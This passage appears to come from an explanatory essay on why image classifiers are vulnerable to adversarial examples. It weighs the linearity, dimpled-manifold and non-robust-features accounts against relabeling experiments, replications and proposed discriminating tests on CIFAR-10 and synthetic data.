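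Suppose a defense based on a true explanation works only 30% of the time, because design or training often goes wrong, while one based on a false explanation works 10% of the time by luck. Each failure multiplies the odds that the explanation is true by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Five independent failures would lower the probability that it is true from 50% to 22%.

The size of the effect depends on the gap between the two success rates. If they are 5% and 3%, five failures reduce even odds only to 0.90 to 1. The second case is probably more realistic. Researchers have broken defenses based on many different ideas, so failure is normal whether or not the underlying explanation is true. The failures are also not independent, because the same training problem affected RBF and saturating units.

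The reply is strongest against the hope that a more nonlinear unit will solve the problem. So many different units have fallen short that "better optimization will fix it" has begun to look like a degenerating defense of that hope.

### Why a successful defense settles little

Multi-step adversarial training does work, but its success is consistent with every major explanation. On the pocket view, the attack finds pockets during training and the network learns to label them correctly. On the linearity view, training reduces the slope at each image.

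In Shamir and colleagues' dimpled manifold model, adversarial training deepens the dimples. An attack moves a training image a short way off the image manifold and across the boundary, so the boundary must move farther out to put the altered image on the correct side. The boundary then has to bend more sharply, which would explain why adversarial training is harder and somewhat reduces accuracy on clean images. Deeper dimples would also explain why adversarial examples for robust networks partly resemble the target class, because the shortest route across the boundary then runs partly along the manifold.

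People draw opposite conclusions from the success of adversarial training. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which images optimized to fool adversarially trained networks also changed the judgments of people who saw them briefly. The post takes this as a clue that better methods can eliminate adversarial examples. A commenter replied that adversarial training only treats the symptom by making the network rely less on certain features. Measuring the network's accuracy under attack doesn't show which view is right.

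### The non-robust features account

Ilyas and colleagues proposed an explanation that also permits adversarial training, and they tested it without building a defense. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labeled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of

y·f(x)

is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made y·f(x + δ) as small as possible within the budget. A useful feature that fails this test is a non-robust feature. For example, a faint texture might have an average of 0.5. If an attacker can lower y·f by 2 with an invisible change, the average becomes −1.5, and the texture now points to the wrong class.

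Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. According to Ilyas and colleagues, networks are vulnerable because they rely on faint patterns that predict the label. Adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn the same patterns, and adversarial training works because it makes these patterns unreliable.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues first trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a target class, used PGD to change the image until the network assigned it to that class, and gave it that class as its new label. The changes had an L2 norm of at most 0.5, so a picture of a dog might now be labeled "ship" but still look like a dog. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

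If the changes were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing useful from them. With randomly chosen target classes, it reached 63.3% accuracy, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, every image of a class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible content would get nearly every test image wrong. The new network still reached 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% in the stricter version.

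A second experiment tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image x, Ilyas and colleagues picked another image at random and changed its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same activations for it as for x. They gave the altered image x's label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a normally trained network.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at L2 0.25 | At L2 0.5 |
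|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Matched to an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Matched to an adversarially trained network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The first three networks differ only in their training images, so nearly linear units and ordinary training do not by themselves determine how vulnerable a network is. But the robust images came from a network that had already been adversarially trained, and much of its robustness did not carry over to the network trained on those images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a repetition of the experiment in which the gap was even wider. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the network trained on robust images had 2.0% accuracy, while the adversarially trained network had 61.6%.

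### What the relabeled images rule out

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to examine these results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially skeptical commenters repeated the relabeling experiment successfully and that no attempt at replication failed. The dispute was about what the results mean, and so again about auxiliary assumptions.

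One assumption is that the altered images contain no visible clue to their new labels. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) found that when the target classes were random, faint robust features could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. Goh found no evidence of such leakage in the stricter version, where the visible content points to the wrong class.

Buckner describes a different objection from Eric Wallace. The changes came from the first network, which had been trained on correct labels, so they could leak information about those labels into the second network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this but replied that only non-robust features could have carried the information.

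Rival explanations can also explain the result. In the dimpled manifold model, suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cat images. An attack moves each cat down by 2ε, which puts it ε past the boundary, and gives it the other label. To classify the moved images, the second network has to put its boundary above them, and if it leaves the same gap of ε, its boundary matches the first network's. The second network then labels ordinary cats correctly, although none of its training images showed a cat labeled "cat". The linearity view can explain the result too. If all networks resemble the same linear classifier, the attack's changes point along that classifier's weights, and a new network can learn the weights from those changes.

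The experiment therefore counts against the idea that adversarial changes are always accidents of a single network, including the version of boundary tilting in which overfitting to particular training images causes the tilt.

Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that such accidents do exist. The paper describes a search for changes that would fool one network while ten others, trained from different random weights, still gave the correct label. With changes limited to 8/255, the search succeeded on 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images. Only 0.8% of these examples transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% of ordinary PGD examples. When Nakkiran repeated the stricter relabeling experiment with these examples, accuracy on correctly labeled images was 2.5%, versus 23.7% with PGD examples. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed useful features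 were the only cause.

Buckner suggested that some of these patterns may be artifacts of the way a network processes images. The Doppler effect is an artifact in this sense, because a passing train's horn seems to change pitch although the horn itself does not change. An artifact can still help with prediction, as the Doppler effect does in weather radar. High accuracy after relabeling therefore shows that the patterns are predictive, but not whether they belong to the images or come from the networks.

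### What a discriminating test would look like

A test can distinguish between two explanations only if they predict different results. It should change one suspected cause, leave the others alone, and measure whether the change actually happened. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* uses a simple control of this kind to test whether hard training images contribute to vulnerability. The paper trains one network without the images that ten small networks always misclassified, and another without the same number of images chosen at random. The network trained without the hard images was more accurate under attack.

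Crawford and colleagues separated two causes of adversarial examples within one network. They called an adversarial example a bug if it changed the attacked network's prediction but barely affected four other networks of the same design. They trained networks with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At a perturbation size of 3/255, the share of successful adversarial examples that were bugs fell from 39.6% to 16.2%. The average change needed to alter the features the networks share stayed at 0.013 per pixel, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network.

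The method would count as a failed defense, since robust accuracy at 3/255 rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%. It is still informative as a test, because it reduced one weakness and left the other unchanged. The measurement assumes that networks with different starting weights learn the same features, so a useful pattern that only one of them had learned would count as a bug.

Artificial data can remove doubt about where the data manifold lies. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and others with points on two concentric spheres, one for each class. A network trained on a million points made no errors on 10 million new ones, yet its boundary was in the wrong place along most of its axes. Some points exactly on the spheres were therefore adversarial examples. This contradicts the claim that all adversarial examples lie off the manifold and fits the original idea that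 adversarial examples are errors too rare for random sampling to find.

A similar design could separate the non-robust features account from the off-manifold account. Researchers would generate images with an obvious difference between the classes, and control whether a faint pattern also predicts the label and whether the images never vary in some directions.

| Artificial dataset | Prediction if non-robust features are the cause | Prediction if unused off-manifold directions are the cause |
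|---|---|---|
| Faint predictive pattern, variation in every direction | Vulnerable | Robust |
| No faint pattern, many directions without variation | Robust | Vulnerable |

All the labels would have to be correct, because overfitting to wrong ones could make a network vulnerable in either row of the table. Nakkiran trained a network on nearly uniform black or white images with slight noise in every pixel and 10% wrong labels. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear classifier could have withstood changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had learned to fit the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image.

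The networks should also be small enough for an exact verification program, such as the one Wong and colleagues used on MNIST, to check, so that the result does not depend on the strength of any attack.
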